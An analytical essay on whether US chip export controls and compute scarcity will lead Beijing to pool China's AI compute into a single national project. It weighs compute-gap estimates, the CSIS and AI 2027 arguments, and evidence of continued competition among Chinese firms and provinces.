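# Whether compute scarcity pushes China toward a centralized national AI project

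## Chip limits, computing power and what a national AI project would be

Since October 2022 the United States has limited the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have far less computing power for AI ("compute") than their American rivals, and Beijing could respond by pooling the country's compute in a single national project. Some analysts expect this, while others think competing firms, provinces and state telecom carriers will keep building their own data centers and training their own models despite the shortage. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about terms, since writers use "centralized" for anything from a zoning plan for data centers to a Chinese Manhattan Project.

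### Why a frontier model needs many chips at once

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones. Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei's Ascend is the leading Chinese line. Designing a chip is a different business from making it. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly the whole world supply. The exception is Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain because American controls restricted its access to TSMC. Its chips made up roughly 6% of the total in 2025.

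That separate supply chain struggles to produce chips in volume. SMIC, China's main chipmaker, cannot buy the best chipmaking machines. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports that fewer than half of the chips SMIC makes with its 7-nanometer process work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

Developers use AI chips to train models and to run them. In training, the chips process a huge amount of data over weeks and adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both draw on the same stock of chips, so a company that is short of them has to choose between building its next model and serving customers of its current one.

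Training a model is harder to divide among machines than answering users' questions. Users' questions are independent of one another, so a company can send them to different machines, or even different cities. In training, each chip handles a piece of one large calculation and has to keep swapping results with the others. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, so the speed of the links between them matters nearly as much as the speed of the chips. According to Blablová and Rahman, Nvidia's own linking technology moves up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, while the common standard that Huawei's Ascend 910C used moves 64. Huawei has since built a faster system, which reaches less than half of Nvidia's bandwidth. A group of chips linked tightly enough to work on one job is called a cluster.

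A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. Epoch AI estimates that training one takes tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. At the 2022 price of $34,000 each, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. The compute used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls. McGuire adds that training is easiest when all the chips are in one location. Training across several sites may still be possible, but how feasible it is remains a separate technical question.

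A country's total computing power is a rather poor guide to what it can do at the frontier. A million chips split into a hundred clusters of ten thousand, each with a different owner, would be plenty for inference but may not be enough to train one frontier model. Blablová and Rahman describe something close to this in China in mid-2025. Huawei's Ascend chips could in theory have performed about 10^28 operations a year between them. But dozens of developers shared the chips, much of the capacity went to inference, and large Huawei clusters had a history of running inefficiently, so Blablová and Rahman judged the chips probably insufficient for a leading model. Big Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training.

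### The American controls

The first broad rule, in October 2022, barred sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. Errors in the rule's specifications let Nvidia keep selling two lightly modified chips, the A800 and H800, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, but began to loosen them later that year. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. Limits on physical shipments had not prevented Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries'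 data centers. Under the latest rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, exporters need a license for chips bound for any data center in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### How large the gap is, and what each number counts

Epoch AI tracks chips through customs records, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. From these records, Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

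China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of their total performance, so the average AI chip in China does about half as much as the average chip elsewhere. Counting chips therefore makes China look closer behind than counting the operations they can perform. Operations are the better guide for training, though they leave out the links between chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. This figure covers purchases by mainland customers and excludes smuggled chips, which may be a large omission. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by that date, and the median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Nvidia chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia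 count toward neither total, since they are outside China and belong to someone else. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise warns that a supercomputer's location does not establish who uses it, a caveat that applies to its own older figures of 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China.

The gap is wider at the level of single sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tracks more than 60 very large AI data centers, some still under construction, and that only three are in China. Huawei's center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. These counts probably miss some Chinese sites. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on AI clusters, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and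 China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

The gap is smaller when measured by spending. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about double the year before. Rhodium estimates China's build-out at 15% to 20% of the American level, or one dollar for every five to seven spent in the United States. Spending is a poor measure of compute, however, because a company that can buy only weaker chips gets less for its money. The spending gap does show that funding is in short supply as well as chips. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States.

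Official Chinese totals of computing power are also hard to compare with American ones, because the two often use different numerical precisions. Chinese totals are usually given in EFLOPS, or quintillions of arithmetic operations per second. Halving the precision, for instance from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do in a second. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so a total of 1,000 EFLOPS equals about a million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic and about half a million if it refers to 8-bit. A ratio between Chinese and American totals can therefore be wrong by a factor of two or four even when both sides have counted their chips correctly. Rated speeds can also mislead. The Ascend 910C is rated at about three quarters of the H100's 16-bit performance, but researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, found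 that it performed about 60% as well.

The United States is ahead several times over on every one of these measures. But the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, so China can add more compute each year than the year before even if its share shrinks. Compute is scarce for Chinese developers in the sense that they don't have enough to keep up with American ones.

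The compute ratio between individual American and Chinese labs bears most directly on pooling. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1 nationally, but at only about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart. Several very large companies divide the American compute among themselves.

### Four degrees of central control

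Writers on Chinese AI describe at least four different arrangements as central control. Here they are in order of how much each takes out of the hands of companies and local governments:

1. Siting: the state coordinates where others build data centers.
2. Marketplace: the state runs a shared exchange, on which owners offer capacity and customers buy it.
3. Allocation: the state decides who gets chips.
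4. Single national project: one state-directed organization commands most of the country's compute and uses it for frontier training.

Since 2022, China's East Data West Computing program has steered computing work toward inland regions with plentiful energy. Planners can choose locations for data centers without knowing what anyone runs in them.

A marketplace goes further, but it leaves the chips with their owners, who can keep whatever they want for themselves. It also suits small jobs better than large ones. Spare capacity is likely to appear in scattered batches of a few hundred chips, each idle for a few days at a time. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them for weeks, and spare chips can't provide that unless distant sites can work together.

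Controlling who may buy chips gives a ministry real power over companies, but it does not necessarily centralize AI development. The ministry could give most of the chips to one lab, share them among twenty labs to keep them all operating, or make buyers take Huawei's products to build up the domestic industry. The US government now decides, license by license, which Chinese buyers may have an H200, yet it is not running a Chinese national AI project.

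Evidence for one degree of centralization is not evidence for the next. A new national exchange for computing power does not show that Beijing has begun to ration chips, and rationing does not show that it has picked a single lab. A government could also skip degrees. If it were in a hurry, it could set up a single project without ever having run a marketplace.

The word "most" in the definition of a single project also matters, because a state laboratory with a sizable cluster of its own would be one more competitor. Evidence of a single project would be an organization with the authority to take compute from the state carriers and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, together with a training run on that compute that its former holders did not choose.

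### Why the number of competitors matters

The chip controls aim to slow Chinese AI by limiting its compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier and describes Chinese labs, especially startups, as short of compute. But if frontier performance depends on how much compute one developer can devote to a single job, a country can make up for part of a shortage by splitting its compute among fewer developers.

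*Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes this argument using rough shares of the world's advanced compute. It puts Google at about 15%, OpenAI at 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek at barely 1%. In the group's scenario, China holds 15% of the world total and begins to concentrate its compute in 2026, putting two thirds of it, or 10% of the world total, into one national effort. Epoch AI now puts China's share at 10%, and two thirds of that would be a little under 7% of the world total, which is within the essay's range for OpenAI. The comparison is loose because the essay's shares are older than Epoch AI's, but it suggests that China could in principle go from having several labs well short of the leaders to having one competitor with the resources of a leading American lab, without importing any more chips. Parrack, who argues that the United States has room to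 slow its frontier development, first addresses the objection that China might pool its compute when America can't.

The arithmetic depends on the assumptions that chips of different makes in different places can work together on one model, that their owners would give them up, and that a national team would use them as effectively as DeepSeek uses its own. If those assumptions hold, controls meant to slow China might also change how many Chinese actors compete at the frontier.

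Chip scarcity could reduce the number of Chinese companies training large models without any decision by Beijing, because labs that cannot get enough chips may stop training them. Several companies would still be competing, with nobody in charge of them all, though from Washington this might look a lot like centralization.

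## The case that scarcity leads Beijing to concentrate compute

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Barath Harithas argues that Beijing will probably gather enough of the country's chips for at least one lab to keep up. Harithas expects this to go beyond letting scarcity reduce the number of Chinese AI labs. The argument reasons from the position of a Chinese planner who can't get enough chips and can't count on a breakthrough in making them.

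### One lab is enough

Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but considers the cluster available to a single lab a better comparison than national totals. The leading American training runs at the time, such as xAI's in Memphis, used about 100,000 chips. China's projected total was more than forty times that number, but the chips were spread across too many owners for a planner trying to assemble a large cluster.

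So the planner doesn't need parity with the United States. Harithas compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a country with far fewer warheads than its rival may still have enough. China would have enough with a cluster on which at least one Chinese lab can nearly match the best American training runs. Harithas therefore expects China to gather chips into clusters of 100,000 or more, and thinks it could keep doing so as American clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000 chips and perhaps to a million. China would pool smuggled chips, the weakened chips that Nvidia made for China, and Huawei's Ascends.

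To support the premise, RAND compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't offer a wide range or supply every market. By this reasoning, a compute shortage first limits how many frontier labs a country can support and how many people their models can serve, and only later weakens its best model. A government that cares mostly about that model can protect it by giving it compute that other models would have used.

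The chip counts are rough. Harithas gives the Chinese total as 4.6 million in one place and 4.8 million in another. The listed chips (790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and B20s, and 1.9 million Ascends) add up to 4.59 million, but the stated American lead of 9.5 million fits only the higher figure. The count also weights all chips equally, which is a bigger problem. RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, along with more electricity and harder engineering. A planner who has to rely on Chinese chips therefore needs many more of them than American cluster sizes suggest.

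### The comparison with the national network

Harithas's main evidence that China has begun pooling compute is the national computing network, a plan to link data centers across the country much like an electricity grid. Its target was more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025. Harithas compares this with the 2.21 million H100s that five American AI companies were projected to have at the end of 2024. At 4 quadrillion operations a second each, those chips total 8,840 EFLOPS, about 30 times the Chinese target.

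The comparison doesn't hold up. The figure of 4 quadrillion is about four times an H100's 16-bit speed. It matches Nvidia's advertised 8-bit speed for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Harithas doesn't state the precision of the Chinese target. If it refers to ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the American total measured the same way is about 2,190 EFLOPS, and the ratio drops from 30 to about 7. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* avoids this kind of mismatch by converting every chip to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's.

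The two numbers also cover different kinds of capacity, since one is a government target for a network and the other is a count of chips in private hands a year earlier. By Harithas's own projection, China would have 1.9 million H20s and B20s by the end of 2025. Even without any Huawei chips, these would supply about 280 EFLOPS at 16 bits if they all ran at the H20's speed. That is nearly the whole target, so the target can't be a measure of China's total AI compute.

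Taken at face value, the 300 EFLOPS figure would even defeat the argument for pooling. At 4 quadrillion operations per second per H100, 300 EFLOPS equals 75,000 H100s, so the entire national network would be smaller than the one American cluster it has to match. Harithas's case is stronger if it rests on the chips that Chinese companies own, but Beijing would then have to get those chips from the companies.

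### What pooling would gain

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and its leading lab has 25 of them, while China has 17 and its leading lab has 5. The numbers are illustrative, but the national ratio is about right. China would have 14 units by Epoch AI's current estimates and 20 by the older figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

Before pooling, the leading Chinese lab has 5 units of compute to the American leader's 25, or 20%. If Beijing gives all 17 Chinese units to one project, that project has 68% of the American leader's compute, 3.4 times what the leading Chinese lab had. The gain depends on how divided Chinese compute was before pooling. If the leading lab already had 10 of the 17 units, pooling would multiply its compute by only 1.7.

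Full pooling would also mean switching off every AI service in China, from chatbots to social network recommendations. If a share *s* of the country's compute keeps serving users, the pool has 17 × (1 − *s*) units. If half is reserved for users, that leaves 8.5 units, or 34% of the American leader's total. If about 71% is reserved, the pool has 5 units, no more than the leading lab had before pooling.

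That calculation is too hard on China, because the American lab has customers as well. If the American lab uses half its compute to serve them, it has 12.5 units left for training and research, and the fairer comparison is between that and the Chinese pool:

| Share of China's compute serving users | Units left to pool | Compared with all 25 units of the US leader | Compared with the 12.5 units the US leader has left |
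|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 | 68% | 136% |
| 30% | 11.9 | 48% | 95% |
| 50% | 8.5 | 34% | 68% |
| 70% | 5.1 | 20% | 41% |
| 80% | 3.4 | 14% | 27% |

With the same stock of Chinese chips, a national project could have a quarter of the American leader's training compute or nearly all of it, depending on how much compute Beijing is willing to take from users. A national project starts at a disadvantage because it inherits the whole country's demand for AI services, while an American lab serves only its own customers. But a government can order every company to ration its users at the same time, whereas an American lab that did so alone would lose customers to its rivals. Central control might therefore help China as much by limiting inference as by pooling chips.

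Every row assumes that the pooled chips can work together on one model, which is doubtful when they are in different cities. The table also leaves out any American response. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that consolidating American compute would multiply the largest project's share by four or five. In the example, full American pooling gives the leading project 100 units. China's 17 units are 17% of that, less than the 20% it started with. Concentration therefore improves China's relative position only while American companies keep competing with one another.

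### When pooling would pay off

Growth at the frontier would soon offset the gain from pooling compute. Since August 2024, the record for the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 3.4-fold increase takes about a year. A partial pool of 8.5 units, 1.7 times what the leading lab had, equals about five months of growth. Berg and Ho likewise think that consolidation alone would bring American scaling forward by about a year. Pooling is a one-time gain, after which the project's compute can grow only as fast as China's supply of chips.

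Harithas expects the strategy to fail eventually because a single frontier model could require millions of chips by 2030, and at that point a patchwork of whatever China can find "will hit a wall". Forecasts of Chinese chip production fit this view. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that sits next to the processor, and Huawei is short of it. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. McGuire calculates that if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

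American policy could ease China's compute shortage, though. McGuire estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would have given it more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Pooling is also unnecessary while a single company can supply enough chips for a training run, which is a weakness in Harithas's argument. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have taken about 2% of China's projected stock in 2025. A large company can assemble that many on its own, and Huawei has. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the company's Horinger site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which takes more than 100,000 Ascends. A run on a million chips would have needed over a fifth of the 2025 stock, probably more than any one Chinese company had. Scarcity therefore gives Beijing a reason to pool only after training runs outgrow what one company can buy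 and before they outgrow what the whole country has.

Horinger is also some evidence that China has not kept pace as Harithas thought it might. Its capacity is about that of the largest American site in late summer 2024. The American record reached 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028. If the trend continues, the American record will have doubled at least twice more by then. Harithas would reply that China may be hiding its largest clusters, and that outsiders might learn of them a year or two late.

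### Whether Beijing wants a frontier lab

Harithas's planner wants the best possible model. Many observers think Beijing cares more about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. If they are right, taking chips away from everyday use to train one model would defeat that goal.

Johnson (2025) disputes this in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Johnson traces it through Chinese policy since 2017, when a national plan listed general AI models among its research targets. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute devoted to AGI. In April 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the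 advantage" in AI. That August, the State Council issued its "AI+" plan, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson concludes that AGI is now a top priority of an increasingly centralized planning system.

Johnson uses the arrangement's official name, the "new national system". The state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products on a large scale. Harithas adds that the Party has concentrated authority over technology at the top. In 2023 it created a Central Science and Technology Commission, led by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who also heads the group that approves mergers and directs research money in the chip industry. If Beijing decided to combine several labs, it would already have an official who has done similar things with chipmakers.

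Johnson's evidence shows Beijing's goal more clearly than how Beijing plans to reach it. Even on the goal, some of the documents never mention AGI, and Johnson infers it from phrases about frontier breakthroughs. The efforts in the article are spread out. Shanghai has its own AGI program, Inner Mongolia and Anhui have hosted competitions, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences has a separate center. The April 2025 Politburo session called for an innovation system led by companies. This evidence fits twenty labs working toward the same official goal as well as it fits a single national project.

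Johnson's account also gives a reason to expect less pooling. Johnson argues that Beijing wants frontier breakthroughs and widespread use of AI equally, because widespread use brings economic growth and political legitimacy. A government with both aims has to leave a large share of its compute with users, so the lower rows of the table apply.

In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads the plan as a sign that export controls are pushing Beijing to get more work out of the chips it already has, partly by pooling compute nationally and sending jobs to wherever there is spare capacity. That is good evidence that scarcity leads to more coordination, but the plan describes something closer to a marketplace than to a single project that uses most of the compute.

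### The *AI 2027* forecast

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed forecast of a Chinese national project. It gives a month-by-month best guess at how AI might develop. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since stressed that they don't know when AGI will arrive, and that 2027 was their single most likely year rather than their median. They considered the forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, so it is fair to check that part against events.

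In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute by mid-2026, the equivalent of 3 million H100s, from smuggling, legal imports and Huawei. Party hawks warn that the race to AGI can no longer be ignored, and the General Secretary begins to nationalize AI research. Companies must immediately start sharing information. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional stand-in for China's leading lab. The government sets up a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data center and secure housing for the researchers.

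In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, almost half of China's AI compute is working for the collective by then, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone. The rest of the compute is running services throughout the economy or sits in many small clusters, and the remaining new chips were already ordered by companies that don't want to give them up.

By February 2027 the zone holds 40% of the country's AI compute, the equivalent of 2 million H100s drawing 2 gigawatts. (A short summary of *AI 2027* credits the zone with 10% of the world's compute, about twice what the full text implies.)

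*AI 2027* forecasts that scarcity will lead China to concentrate its compute, but that this won't be enough to catch up. In its scenario, DeepCent uses nearly all of China's compute in August 2027, but that is 10% of the world total, compared with 20% for the leading American company and 70% for all American companies together. China has also stolen an American model by then, yet DeepCent still advances at half the leader's pace, mainly because it lacks compute. Meanwhile, the White House draws up plans to seize other American companies' data centers and raise the leader's share to 50%.

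The part of the scenario about scarcity has held up well. Epoch AI now puts China's share of compute at 10%, close to the scenario's 12%. Supply has tightened further this autumn. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia assumed no data-center revenue from China in its fourth-quarter outlook.

The nationalization has not happened. In June 2026, the month when it might have begun, *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) described brutal competition among Chinese AI companies. In September, *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) summed up the Chinese system as "managed pluralism". Companies have kept building their own large clusters. The cloud provider JD Cloud and the chipmaker Moore Threads plan a 100,000-chip cluster open to companies across industries, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026).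 The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

Beijing's big push in 2026 was for a national computing grid. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports a draft five-year plan for a national network of AI data centers, with 80% of the technology from Chinese suppliers. Limited chip production could delay it, according to *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026). In July, officials and engineers presented the grid as a public utility that would make computing as easy to get as electricity (*National computing grid to become 'public utility'*, China Daily, 2026). A grid for everyone is nearly the opposite of a zone reserved for one lab. The state has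 shown more interest in controlling the best models. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) says regulators were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to them, which would tighten Beijing's hold on the labs without merging them.

The closest thing to the scenario's zone is a 1-gigawatt project at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which Forkast, a trade news site, links to DeepSeek. Forkast suggests that the state is preparing the company to be central to its long-term compute strategy. A single report is thin evidence, and DeepSeek is also preparing to sell shares on the Shanghai stock market, which would be odd if the lab were about to be merged into a state collective. If the project is real, it could give one favored company an enormous site while its competitors keep theirs.

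Kokotajlo and colleagues may just have predicted centralization too early. In their scenario, China is short of chips for years before it nationalizes anything, and the General Secretary acts only when persuaded that the race to AGI is too important to leave to companies. Scarcity explains why China responds by pooling compute, but it responds at all only because the General Secretary changes his mind. In reality, that change could still be years away or might never come.

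## The case that Chinese AI stays divided among competing firms and provinces

Some analysts expect Chinese AI to stay divided because they think Beijing prefers to have many companies compete. Others think provincial governments and the companies themselves would make a single project hard to set up even if Beijing wanted one. These reasons lead to different forecasts because Xi Jinping could drop a preference for competition within weeks, as the General Secretary does in *AI 2027*, but changing how thirty provinces spend their money would take much longer.

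### "The government builds the stage"

Yu's term "managed pluralism" falls under the first reason. It comes from an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The state plans power plants and data centers together, trains researchers, and guarantees Chinese chipmakers a minimum level of demand through procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance to state-linked data centers. Companies then compete using what the state has built. Even in chips, where the state intervenes heavily, Yu lists at least five protected companies: Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren and Alibaba.

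In *Why China's approach to scaling AI could determine who wins*, Yang and Zhang compare the Chinese state to a platform company such as Apple, which sets the rules under which other firms compete. In their account, Beijing doesn't judge the system by whether individual firms make money. Many Chinese solar companies are struggling, yet China controls more than 80% of the solar-panel supply chain. If AI works the same way, Beijing has no reason to merge a dozen labs just because they are losing money in a price war.

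The solar precedent shows that Beijing will put up with a lot of waste, but duplicate solar factories mostly wasted money, which Chinese banks and local governments could replace. AI is different because duplicate training runs use up chips, and China can't get more of those just by lending more.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, has a chapter on the leading role of companies in innovation. In DigiChina's forum, Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says he thinks the planners want to give companies more power and resources because too many Chinese discoveries are made in state universities and institutes and never reach the market. Under the plan, "leading enterprises" get more autonomy to choose technical routes and partners and decide how to spend funds.

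This autonomy is narrow. In Euclera's English translation, the promise appears in a sentence about companies that take on national research tasks. Alibaba, for example, would get more freedom in how it carries out a job for the state, but the sentence leaves open whether it could turn the job down.

However, one chapter of the plan points toward centralization. It calls for improving the "new whole-of-nation system", another translation of the "new national system" that Johnson describes, and for using "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in critical technologies. The technologies it names are chips, basic software, machine tools, biomanufacturing, advanced materials and high-end instruments. AI models are not among them. The next section covers AI, alongside quantum technology and biotechnology, in milder language about research and practical use. The plan therefore gives much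 clearer support to a national mobilization for making chips than to one for training models. Even for the critical technologies, the methods include "race-track" selection, in which several teams work on the same problem and the state backs the one that does best.

Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management, also writing for DigiChina, describes how the state gets companies to cooperate without ordering them to. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese AI chips. The AI company Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final because it had to do so to win large public contracts. Sun's account probably understates the compulsion, since Lin reports that Beijing now blocks companies from buying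 some American chips that they could legally import. But those companies still decide what to train on the chips they have.

### How provinces compete for AI companies

The second reason is that local officials have a career incentive to attract AI companies. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* explains that provincial and city leaders win promotion by producing visible results, during their time in office, in sectors that Beijing has marked as strategic. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, lists four criteria for assessing regional leaders: jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation, and social stability. A successful AI company helps with at least the first three. So when Beijing makes AI a priority, officials in many places try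 to attract AI companies at the same time, and each copies whatever offers seem to work elsewhere.

Compute vouchers are one of these offers. The local government pays part of a company's bill for renting computing power from a data center. The NDRC, China's economic planning agency, first encouraged vouchers nationally in December 2023, and Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Chengdu, Shandong, Henan and others now issue them. American Affairs puts the usual subsidy at 30% to 60% of the cost and a standard voucher at $140,000 to $200,000. At the 60% rate, a company with a $300,000 bill would use a $180,000 voucher and pay the remaining $120,000.

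| City | Share of compute costs covered, according to American Affairs |
|---|---|
| Beijing | 40% for Chinese-made compute, 30% for foreign |
| Shenzhen | 50% for established companies, up to 60% for start-ups |
| Hangzhou | Up to 60%, with single vouchers worth as much as $1.1 million |
| Shanghai | 80% of training fees |

Cities also compete by offering investment funds, free office space and loan guarantees. Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, is developing a $13 billion state fund for AI. It pays developers 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product useful in manufacturing or heavy industry.

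These sums matter to a start-up but are tiny by the standards of frontier training. At the 2022 price of $34,000 per H100, Hangzhou's largest voucher would buy about 32 chips. An American Affairs essay puts the city's whole voucher program at 10 billion yuan over four years, which would buy roughly 44,000 chips. That total may be unreliable, because the essay bases it on a city plan that covers only three years. Vouchers help small developers survive and bring paying customers to local data centers, but they spread compute among more users and do very little to produce a frontier model.

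Lin says more than thirty provincial governments are backing rival AI companies, sometimes ones based in other provinces. Anhui's AI plan cites competition with other regions as the reason for its investments. Graylin and colleagues add that local governments often want shares in the start-ups they help. A province that has invested in a lab would risk losing jobs, tax revenue and prestige if the lab's researchers and chips went to a national project elsewhere, so its leaders would have good reason to delay the move. This is an inference from their incentives, since no province has yet had to choose between its own lab and a national project.

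Xi tried to curb this duplication in July 2025, when he complained that provinces kept choosing the same few industries, including AI and computing power, and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" But a year later, the Chongqing Municipal People's Government set a target of more than 250 billion yuan by 2030 for the core industries of the city's "intelligent economy" in its five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). The plan also aims for more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents.

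Chongqing's plan is weak evidence that provinces pull against Beijing, because its 90% figure matches the central government's own target for 2030. The city is doing what Beijing asked, though it hasn't taken Xi's advice about specializing. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2026) likewise finds that local governments use financial support to get AI companies to follow central objectives. Central money also encourages local spending, since provinces usually have to put up their own funds to get capital from the 60-billion-yuan National AI Industry Investment Fund.

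So Beijing could turn the same ambitions toward centralization by rewarding officials for different results. Some provinces might welcome a national project. Resistance would come mainly from places with frontier AI companies to protect, and Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province in the southwest, has none. It has more than fifty data centers, whose users include Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and it has built its AI strategy around cheap hydroelectric power. Its governor could gain far more from hosting a national training center than from defending the independence of labs in Hangzhou.

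Beijing has also shown that it can overrule even the largest companies. After Jack Ma publicly criticized financial regulators, the government cancelled Ant Group's $37 billion share sale and fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. But getting rival engineering teams to work together on one model takes much more skill than stopping a share sale. Beijing may still be able to centralize AI, though doing so would probably be slow and mean losing some of the work Chinese labs are doing now.

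### More contenders or fewer?

Lin describes the rivalry among China's 5,100 AI companies as "involution" (*neijuan*), meaning competition so intense that everyone works harder for less. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Companies also hire away each other's researchers, sometimes for millions. In 2025 the government launched a campaign against involution, urging companies in several industries, including AI, to compete on quality instead of price, but the following year DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4-Pro by 75%.

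The count of 5,100 includes all kinds of AI businesses, so it is a poor guide to how many could build a frontier model. Model rankings are more useful. On March 10, 2026, Chinese developers were behind seven of the 28 most capable language models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). In June, Chang (2026) found in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that developers were still competing aggressively on price as their models grew.

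The next month, Moonshot AI, a private Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Alibaba then previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot came close to the frontier without a national project, which weakens the case that China needs one.

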